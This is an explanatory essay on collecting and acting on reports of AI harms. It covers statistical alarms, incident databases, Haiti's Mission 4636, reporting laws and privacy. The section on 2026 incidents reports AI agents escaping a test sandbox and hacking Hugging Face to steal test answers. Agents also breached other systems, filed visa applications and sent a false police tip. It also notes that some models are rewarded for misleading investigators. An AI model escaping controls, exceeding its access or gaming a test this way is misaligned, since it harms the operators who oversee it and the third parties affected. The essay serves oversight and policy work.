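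A survey is a better way to find the reporting rate. Suppose a developer asks 10,000 randomly chosen users about the past year, and 100 describe a harm, eight of whom had reported it. This directly gives the share of users harmed, 1%, and a reporting rate of about 8%, which the developer can use to interpret reports that arrive between surveys. At that rate, 400 reports would represent about 5,000 cases of harm. With only eight reporters in the survey, the true number could plausibly be from 2,700 to 10,000, but that range is still much more informative than the report count alone. The survey would still miss people who don't know that the software harmed them.

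### An alarm that updates with every report

Dai and colleagues propose pooling complaints in a scheme they call *aggregated individual reporting*. The organisation running the scheme combines reports as they arrive and acts when it sees certain patterns. That organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. One hospital system already collects clinicians' comments on the AI tool that writes up their appointments. Software grouped the comments by subject and found several kinds of error that might affect patients' safety.

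The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns in the same data.

To spot a pattern early, staff need a test they can apply after every report. Suppose a new version of a chatbot accounts for 20% of use. If it is no more harmful than the older versions, and its users report just as readily, it should receive about 20% of the reports. The test should alert staff if the share is closer to 40%.

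The evidence score starts at 1, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 20. Each report about the new version multiplies the score by 0.4/0.2, or 2, because such a report is twice as likely if the new version's share of reports is 40% as if it is 20%. Each report about an older version multiplies the score by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

12 of 20 reports about the new version: 2¹² × 0.75⁸ ≈ 410

8 of 20 reports about the new version: 2⁸ × 0.75¹² ≈ 8

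Twelve reports out of 20 are more than enough to set off the alarm. Eight out of 20 matches the 40% that staff were worried about, but with so few reports, that split could easily be a coincidence. If the next 20 split the same way, the evidence will reach about 66. The order of the reports doesn't change these totals, though an early run of reports about the new version could set off the alarm sooner.

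Staff can check the evidence after every report without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%. If the true share is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. That gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Anyone who repeated an ordinary significance test after every report would eventually get a false alarm.

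### When the new version's users complain more

The 5% limit accounts only for coincidence. It fails if people who use the new version are more willing to report, perhaps because enthusiasts try new versions first or because the developer has asked them for feedback.

Suppose both versions are equally harmful, but users of the new one report twice as readily. Its share of reports will be:

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1/3

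The evidence will now tend to grow as reports come in. After 90 reports, 30 of them about the new version, it will be about 34, and the alarm will have sounded even though nothing is wrong with the new version. Further reports will make this false alarm look better founded.

A version that was twice as harmful would also receive a third of the reports if reporters were equally willing to report. A test that looks only at the share of reports therefore can't distinguish greater harm from greater willingness to report. Staff could prevent this false alarm by raising the share they regard as normal from 20% to 33%, but the test would then not reliably detect a version that was twice as harmful.

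The developer can avoid much of this problem by choosing at random who gets the new version. The two groups of users should then be about equally ready to report, as long as nobody tells one group to look out for faults. An outside organisation cannot assign versions, but it can look at complaints that the new version could not have caused, such as billing errors. If users of the new version also send a third of those, they probably just complain more.

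Vaccine researchers call such comparisons *negative controls*. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, used 93 conditions that nobody believes the 2009 swine flu vaccine causes, such as bruised toes. When they compared vaccinated patients' health records with records from the previous year, the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of many of these conditions. Comparing each patient's weeks after vaccination with the same patient's other weeks removed most of this error. In their data, correcting for such bias made a bigger difference than correcting for repeated checks. The same may well be true of AI reporting systems, since they will have much less information about their reporters than a hospital has about its patients.

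### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the main US collection of reports about possible vaccine side effects. Patients can report, and manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. A single report does not establish that a vaccine caused an illness, so the agencies look for illnesses that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate.

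*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) tests a more general version of the alarm on VAERS data. It checks many groups at once for any whose share of the reports is much larger than its share of the population. Each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm, so the alarm requires stronger evidence when there are more groups.

COVID-19 vaccines slightly raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. Doctors first noticed individual cases in early 2021, and later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. The researchers took the myocarditis reports from VAERS in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. The table gives the results for the version of the test that works like a series of bets.

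| Over-representation needed for an alarm | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Boys aged 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | After 61 reports (23 March) | After 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 times | After 69 reports (28 March) | After 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3 times | After 80 reports (5 April) | After 302 reports (15 May) |

Two other versions of the test also flagged young men first, and the three versions did so after between 34 and 111 reports. They flagged boys later, partly because those aged 12 to 15 could not get the vaccine until May.

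These results are impressive, but the researchers already knew which illness to look for. A live system watching hundreds of illnesses would need more reports. The test also does not show that the vaccine caused the myocarditis, which is more common in young men even without vaccination.

To draw a conclusion about harm, analysts also have to limit how much reporting habits can differ. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its members report at most *b* times as readily as average, then:

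relative risk ≥ β / b

With β at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average person. If *b* could be 2, the same reports would not show that the group suffers the harm more often than average.

Dai and colleagues' second test was closer to the hidden AI systems that people rarely report. It used 2019 data on 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage. The researchers counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated three patterns. In the first, people with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In the second, everyone complained, and in the third, people with the weakest finances complained most.

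With a low alarm threshold of 1.2, the betting version needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag a group, depending on the pattern. The groups it flagged first had suffered the harm about 1.7 times as often as average. Raising the threshold to 1.8 increased the average to between 4,629 and 16,425 reports. A faster version of the test was less reliable. At a threshold of 1.6, when people with the weakest finances complained most, the groups it flagged were on average only 5% more likely than other applicants to suffer the harm.

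Several hundred reports is a realistic number for a big lender, but applicants would have to know that they could report. A single refusal proves very little, and most applicants would not know whether theirs was unusual, which is one reason to collect the reports in one place.

Researchers using VAERS also have information that AI reporting systems usually lack. They could get the number of vaccinated people from a government dataset, although they had to estimate the counts for some combinations of age and sex. Each vaccine is a named product, and doctors agree fairly well on what counts as myocarditis. A chatbot, by contrast, may change several times a year without its users knowing, its developer may not publish how many people use each version, and "bad advice" is a much vaguer category than myocarditis. An AI developer could remove at least the first two obstacles by recording the version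 with every report and publishing monthly usage figures.

### What spread in April 2025, and what did not

No formal system combined the complaints about the excessively flattering GPT-4o update. Dai and colleagues suggest in their paper on aggregated individual reporting that Twitter did so informally. Likes and reposts pushed similar complaints to the top of people's feeds, which made it obvious that many users had noticed the same fault and disapproved of it.

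People could share examples of this fault unusually easily, because it seemed to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and anyone could produce a funny one. People who used the model for quantitative work complained that it had become worse at that too. OpenAI could also fix the problem quickly by restoring the previous version.

At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Some of these crises had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not have been the only cause. National publications covered the stories, but no similarly quick fix followed. The problem was harder to solve because there was no single update to undo. Dai and colleagues also suspect that long personal stories are less persuasive evidence of a general fault than thousands of similar screenshots.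 That is plausible, but nobody can test it with two cases that differ in so many other ways.

Other faults are even less likely to spread. A transcription tool that sometimes changes the timing of a drug doesn't produce a funny screenshot, and the patient may not want to post their medical record. A formal system can pick up such faults because it gives ten dull reports from ten clinics as much weight as ten popular posts, if its staff know how many clinics use the tool.

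Social media can still provide early clues. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that reports of using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support rose substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Analysts watching the forum at the time could have spotted the rise almost immediately. But they could not have said what share of users did this, or whether the new model caused the rise, because people choose what to post and the forum has no record of conversations nobody posted about.

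### Trends in AI incident databases

AI incident databases mostly record news events, which are further removed from harm than user complaints are. Dai and colleagues cite an AI Incident Database entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software. The entry records a controversy over how the police used the software, not a case of it identifying the wrong person. Counting such entries shows roughly how many news events of each kind there were.

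A harm enters these databases only if someone tells a journalist or files a lawsuit, an editor decides the story is worth publishing, and the database picks it up. The likelihood of each step can change from year to year. If harm from chatbots grows by 50% and each case becomes four times as likely to make the news, the number of entries will grow sixfold. If harm doubles but journalists lose interest, so that each case is only a quarter as likely to make the news, the number will halve.

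This is probably a large part of why entries about chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's monitor rose so much faster than the estimated number of harmful conversations. A chart of the entries would have suggested a sudden crisis in 2025, but by that estimate such conversations were already common in 2024.

The databases are much better at showing that something can happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that transcription software can put an invented drug claim in a patient's record. Several cases from different companies suggest that the weakness is not confined to one product. The date of the earliest entry shows that a problem had appeared by then, though it may have begun long before. Ten verified cases also mean that there were at least ten in total.

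Comparisons between kinds of harm are riskier. Deepfakes of politicians are public by design and attract news coverage, while the wrongful refusal of an insurance claim arrives in a private letter. If a database contains 50 times as many deepfakes as refusals, a government should not conclude that deepfakes deserve 50 times as much attention. A well-known company will also have more entries than an obscure supplier whose software does the same damage.

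Analysts could check how much of a trend comes from news coverage by following a harm that is also counted another way, such as the automated-driving crashes that companies must report to US regulators. If entries about these crashes double in a year while the official count stays the same, coverage or editing has probably changed. This comparison would show how much the number of entries can change when the harm hasn't, but it wouldn't give an exact correction for chatbots, since journalists may lose interest in car crashes just as they become interested in chatbots.

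## Where reports go: responders, developers, regulators and the public

A single report, or a good estimate of how often an AI system harms people, is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the system, repair the damage or warn others. Collecting, checking and queuing reports takes staff time, and people have to relive bad experiences to file them. That effort is wasted if whoever receives the finished record does nothing with it, as nearly happened in Haiti.

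### Who was reading the messages in Haiti

For its first three days, Mission 4636 sent translated messages to two people from InSTEDD, a technology non-profit. They worked at the Port-au-Prince airport and passed reports to the search and rescue teams by hand. They knew of only one person rescuers had reached this way, and they left shortly before messages began to arrive in large numbers. The organisers tried to interest other relief organisations, mostly without success, and at the start of the second week they almost closed the project. A little over two days later, they learned that the US Coast Guard was using the feed and wanted more messages. It is not clear how long the Coast Guard had been reading it.

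From then on, responders followed the feed in real time. The US military credited it with saving hundreds of lives and helping to get the first deliveries of aid to thousands of people. Most of the responses the organisers saw were deliveries of supplies outside the capital, not rescues from the rubble. These are estimates from the people most involved, and they don't show which messages led to which deliveries.

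There is much less evidence that responders used the public Haiti crisis map. The coordinator of Mission 4636 found no evidence that the map had contributed to the responses to the project's messages. By the coordinator's account, Morrow and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their independent evaluation. Their conclusion is less firm than it sounds because they lacked the time and money to work in Haiti as well as Boston, as they had planned, and so could not question the people who had sent the messages.

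Even a responder's thanks can be misleading about who processed a report. Two members of the Haitian diaspora, a designer in Montreal and a writer in France, processed reports of people who needed emergency care in Grand Goâve. The reports went straight to responders through the direct feed, and the US Marine Corps saved two lives. The Marines then thanked the students in Boston, who couldn't have known that others had done the work.

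The map's supporters give a more favourable account. Patrick Meier recalled that FEMA phoned on the third day after the earthquake and told the team to keep mapping because "it's saving lives", according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. The map did not yet include any messages from 4636. The call suggests that somebody at FEMA valued the map, but it does not show which decisions the map changed. The crew of the USS Carl Vinson, an aircraft carrier off the coast, also asked the students to help identify coordinates. That is better evidence that the team was useful, though the crew wanted the students' help finding places rather than the map itself.

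Andrej Verity, an information manager at the UN's humanitarian office, was working 18 to 20 hours a day when someone sent him a link to the map. He saw "a bunch of red circles" and could do nothing with them, though other users had better experiences. His complaint led Ushahidi and other mapping groups to work with him and with aid agencies on protocols for supplying the kind of data that agencies needed. When the civil war in Libya intensified in March 2011, Verity asked Ushahidi to help.

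Before opening the form to the public, the people running an AI reporting system should get at least one organisation to agree to read the reports and to explain what it can act on and in what format.

### One report, several recipients

An AI report often concerns several organisations with different powers. Suppose the stroke patient whose insurer relied on faulty software decides to complain. Four recipients could each do something useful, but not all of them need to know who she is.

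| Recipient | What it can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Restore her payments | Her name and case number |
| Developer | Test the software for the same error | The medical facts and the version, if known, without her name |
| Regulator | Demand records and look for a pattern | The full complaint, in confidence |
| Incident database | Warn other patients | A summary that does not identify her |

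For now, she would probably have to write to each of them separately. Eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared have some process for passing reports to other organisations. But the researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same weakness.

Their own system, FLARE-AI, is designed to do this work for the reporter. It turns the answers on the form into a file that other organisations' software can read. If the reporter has named a model, the program suggests sending the report to the model's developer and to relevant security bodies and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, and the program delivers the report by email or directly into the recipients' systems, storing nothing by default.

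Much of this is still a plan. Longpre and colleagues describe dozens of possible recipients, and several organisations have promised to connect, but the July 2026 demonstration reaches only a few. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare filings for regulators, so a developer that learns through it of an incident covered by law must still notify the authorities itself.

A reporting system that stores nothing protects reporters and gives attackers no central list of unrepaired flaws to steal. It also leaves nobody with a record of who received a report and whether they replied. Ten recipients may each assume that another is investigating. If several of them publish the report, one complaint may look like several. A shared reference number would prevent this overcounting. The system could also name one recipient as the lead and set a deadline for that recipient to take the case or hand it over, so that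 they don't all wait for each other.

Some large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to warn one another about exploitable flaws, attacks on their models and dangerous new capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In late 2025 it was unclear how the companies were using the agreement. It is limited to national security and public safety, so it would not cover a false statement in one patient's record.

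### A system in which companies must answer

Delivering a report does not oblige anyone to respond, but companies have a legal duty to respond to complaints forwarded by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A customer sends the bureau a complaint about a loan or a bank account, and the bureau passes it to the company through a secure portal. Under the bureau's long-standing procedure, the company generally has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 in more complicated cases. The customer can read the response and comment on it.

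The bureau also publishes complaints in a database, without customers' names. A complaint appears once the company has responded or after 15 days, whichever comes first, so a company can't keep it out by not responding. The bureau publishes the customer's own description only if the customer agrees, and removes identifying details first.

A company can close a complaint by giving an explanation, without changing anything, and the bureau does not usually decide who was right. The lack of known enforcement actions suggests the bureau has been better at getting replies to individual complaints than at acting on patterns across them.

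Forwarding complaints about AI systems to the companies responsible would work best where the company already knows the person complaining, as an insurer or a bank does. It would be harder with anonymous chatbot users, because the company may be unable to find their conversations without a session identifier. A private incident database cannot compel companies to answer, but it can forward every complaint and publish the share that each company answered within 15 days.

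### Legal deadlines in December 2026

Legislators have so far focused on making AI companies report to governments. Sidhu and colleagues describe the deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) covers the rules for the most powerful models.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
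| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |

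The three states use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. In California, the public can also report incidents through the portal run by Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of the model. Few people outside the company could know about internal use, and a frightened user is unlikely to know the legal definition.

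Cal OES "shall" review the reports that developers send, but only "may" review reports from the public. The office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which will leave out any public report it has not reviewed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary. The summary will be anonymous, and Johnson (2025) points out that the public will not learn which models were involved. The original reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

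A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The office that runs the reporting channel still has much freedom in how it does so. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California must make early.

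### The incidents of 2026 that fell below the threshold

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in a closed environment without internet access, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

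California officials said this did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law arguably did not apply. The breach fell short of the three categories that require harm, one of which is a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That left the category for deceptive models, which has three conditions that must all hold:

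- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls.** The agents bypassed their restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The public facts did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- **This happened outside a test designed to provoke it.** The test was for hacking inside a closed environment, not for an attack on a real company, so this condition was arguably met.
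- **The event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.** This was the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

Arnold and Llerena point out that this is circular. The law requires a report only if a model deceived someone or has become more dangerous, but officials often need the details of the incident to judge whether either happened. Even if a report had been mandatory, OpenAI would have had to provide little more than a date and a short description. It would not have had to explain how it built the sandbox, how it noticed the breach, or how quickly it warned those affected.

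OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. In August, it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether the EU's definition covered the breach. Fischer and Presta write that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. On 4 December, however, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was still planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

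Fischer and Presta describe two of the other incidents that came to light that autumn, and Hoefer (2026) describes two more in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

| What happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI told the government a month after discovering the breach, by email to a general public inbox |
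| Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website | The model filed them across May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

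A shorter legal deadline would have helped in only some of these cases. Deadlines such as California's start when the developer discovers the incident. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before that, so even a 72-hour rule could have removed only the last few days. The police had the tip from July, but unless they knew that an AI had written it, they had no reason to contact Anthropic. Recipients may be the first to see such an incident and still be unable to report it to the right company.

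The federal government began to respond in October, when the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They also include near misses, and ask companies to preserve evidence, find the cause and strengthen their controls before resuming work. The practices would probably cover the visa applications. By the end of November, no federal law clearly required companies to report such events.

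GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes seven changes to state and EU rules:

1. Include near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
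7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Easier tracing would probably help outsiders most, because a police department or a hacked company would know whom to contact. Including near misses would have brought in more of the 2026 cases, but could overwhelm a small agency with reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for little information about a wide range of events and keeping the demanding requirements for a narrow range.

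Legal protection for incident reports is the most contentious proposal. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies avoid writing down what their systems did wrong because people suing them could obtain the documents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies to contribute to a shared pool of incidents, but they have not done so in the way he hoped. A jury's decision against Meta and Google in March 2026, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending, gave company lawyers another reason for caution. But if protection is too broad, an injured person could lose the best evidence of what happened. One compromise is to bar plaintiffs from using the report in court but let them demand the logs and other records behind it.

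The Australian case also crossed a border. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for deciding when a country should refer an AI incident for international handling, and propose eight. Until governments agree on criteria, a company whose agent causes problems abroad should at least know which office to contact.

These changes would do little for the patient with the false drug claim, because the state laws cover catastrophes and the federal guidance covers agents that escape their controls. Someone who suffers an ordinary injury from an AI system still depends on product regulators, courts, complaint handlers and independent databases.

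### Models and agents that no single developer controls

All these duties depend on a developer being able to see what its model is doing, which is often impossible with open-weight models because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. The models' developers could not have monitored the worm or shut it down.

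*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo to New York State. The state's RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the computing power and money it took to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that these are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is, which depends more on how independently it acts, which tools it can use and where people use it. A cheap model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business.

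They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on the model and use it. For a report about an open model, the most useful recipient may be the company that made the agent, the platform that distributes it, or the cloud provider whose machines it runs on. If the agent got in through a software flaw, the software's maker should be told first, because fixing the flaw also stops other attackers from using it.

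Extending the duty to thousands of small firms would burden them, since many have no safety staff. The memo also warns that some actors already have an incentive under the RAISE Act to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that developers train some models in ways that reward the models for misleading testers and investigators, so investigators cannot rely on an agent's explanation of what it did.

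### Publishing reports without exposing people

Publication can warn people whom no private channel would reach, and it can help outsiders scrutinize an incident. After the Hugging Face breach, researchers, including some at OpenAI and its competitors, examined the public facts and raised many of the questions missing from the official process. But publication can also harm the people in the reports.

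The students who ran the Haiti map asked two professors whether they could publish messages that people had sent to 4636. The professors said it would be acceptable if the senders knew they were writing to a public map. Clémenzo later studied 15 people whose messages were on the map. All of them remembered 4636, but only two had heard of the map. Fifteen people can't represent every sender, but the result suggests that the professors' condition was not met.

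A leaked document then showed that the US Department of Homeland Security was monitoring 50 websites, including the public map, for information about potentially dangerous people. The coordinator of Mission 4636 concluded that the department must have logged some senders as potential threats. The document doesn't prove that, but people who texted for water had not agreed to risk being logged as threats. Only the small share of Mission 4636's messages that reached the map was exposed to this monitoring.

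Publishing reports can also drive away the people who know most. Libyans and people with close ties to the country helped build a map of the 2011 civil war on condition that it stayed private. When the UN's humanitarian office decided to make it public, every Libyan volunteer left. A location that was safe to record could also put somebody in danger later, because government forces briefly recaptured some areas from which people had sent reports favouring the rebels.

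Many AI incident reports contain private conversations, and some contain instructions for causing harm, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison. The usual precautions don't work equally well for both problems.

| Precaution | Private conversation | Harmful instructions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Little help, because it stays private | Helps if the developer can fix the flaw | Other users don't know about the danger in the meantime |
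| Redaction | Helps, though the remaining details may identify someone | Helps if the summary does not give the method away | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| Totals only | Strong protection if the numbers are large | Strong protection | Individual failures disappear |
| Restricted access | Depends on who gets in and how they store it | Depends on the same things | Somebody has to choose who gets in |

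Delaying publication works for flaws that a company can repair. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days before they publish, and this deadline also keeps the company from postponing the repair indefinitely. But a recipe for a poison is just as dangerous after 90 days, so staff should never publish it. They can still report that the model gave one, along with the model version and the date of the repair.

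Redaction requires removing identifying details as well as names. "A teacher in her forties at a village clinic, treated on 3 May for a rare blood disease" could identify someone to many people in the village. Staff could change this to "a patient at a clinic, spring 2026" without losing anything an engineer needs. They should also check screenshots and files, which may contain names that the text does not.

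Totals have a similar weakness when the numbers are small. If a system publishes 12 cases for a county and 11 for the county outside its only town, anyone can work out that the town had one case. Staff can combine small groups or withhold counts below a minimum, perhaps ten, and should check that readers can't recover a missing count by subtraction. They can protect patients without hiding companies' names. California's anonymous summary will protect developers, and customers won't be able to use it to choose a safer product.

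Restricted access lets researchers study full reports that aren't published online. It would suit a collection of conversations about suicide, which could teach people a great deal about how chatbots fail, but no one who submits such a conversation should find it on a public website. Researchers should have to state their purpose, keep the data secure and delete it afterwards. If the company under suspicion can decide who gets access, it may keep its critics out.

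The form should therefore ask for separate permissions to send the report to the company, share it with approved researchers, publish a summary, and publish the person's own words. None of the boxes should start ticked. Reporters can change their minds later, but staff should explain that they can't recall copies other people have already made.

### Telling reporters what happened

Mission 4636's organisers wanted to send people more than an automatic reply. Three organisations offered to answer individual requests, but none did. The organisers had hidden senders' phone numbers from most volunteers because they feared someone would promise help that was not coming. They stopped hiding the numbers after moving to a platform that recorded who had seen each message.

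The volunteers were good at replying, and usually told people where to find the nearest aid station or how the food coupons worked. Some sent their own money to groups of around 200 people. At the time, the organisers knew of no case in which the military had responded to a request for food alone from fewer than 1,000 people. The organisers kept the volunteers' gifts quiet so that others who sent reports would not expect the same.

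An AI reporting system can help people in the same way even when nobody has time to investigate. It could tell the patient with the false drug claim how to get a medical record corrected, and the stroke patient how to appeal. People should get this advice as well as a reply about their report. They also need a reference number, the names of the organisations that received the report, and the date of the next update. Those who left no contact details could use a random code to check on their case.

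Under SB 53, an employee who reports a serious danger through a large developer's internal channel must receive a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. The law doesn't give the same right to members of the public who use the state's portal. Extending it to them would take some staff time, but even a reply saying that no one has looked at the report yet would help people decide to seek help elsewhere.

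The people running a system should also publish how well recipients respond. Time to acknowledgement is easy to measure and almost worthless if a machine sends the acknowledgement, so the clock should stop only when a person has read the report. The time it takes to close a report can mislead too. Here are two invented companies that each received 100 well-supported reports:

| | Company A | Company B |
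|---|---|---|
| Closed within 30 days | 95 | 60 |
| Fault corrected or harm put right within 30 days | 10 | 45 |

If the system publishes only the number of closed reports, Company A looks better even though it closed most of its reports just by sending a letter. "Resolved" should mean that someone fixed the fault, remedied the harm or showed that the report was mistaken. Reporters should be able to dispute the label, and the system should publish how often they do.

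Leaving out unfinished cases makes a company look faster than it is. Suppose a company has closed 60 of 100 reports, 30 of them within five days. It can truthfully announce a median of five days, but it had closed only 30 of the 100 reports by then. The median for all 100 is the time it took to close 50 reports, which might be 40 days. A simpler measure to publish is the share of all reports from a given month that the company closed within 30 days, calculated once every report is at least 30 days old.

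But these figures are accurate only if the company fixed what it said it fixed. To check, staff can repeat the original test a month later and watch for new reports of the same fault. If the transcription software still adds false mentions of drug use, they should reopen the case and count its age from the day of the first patient's report.
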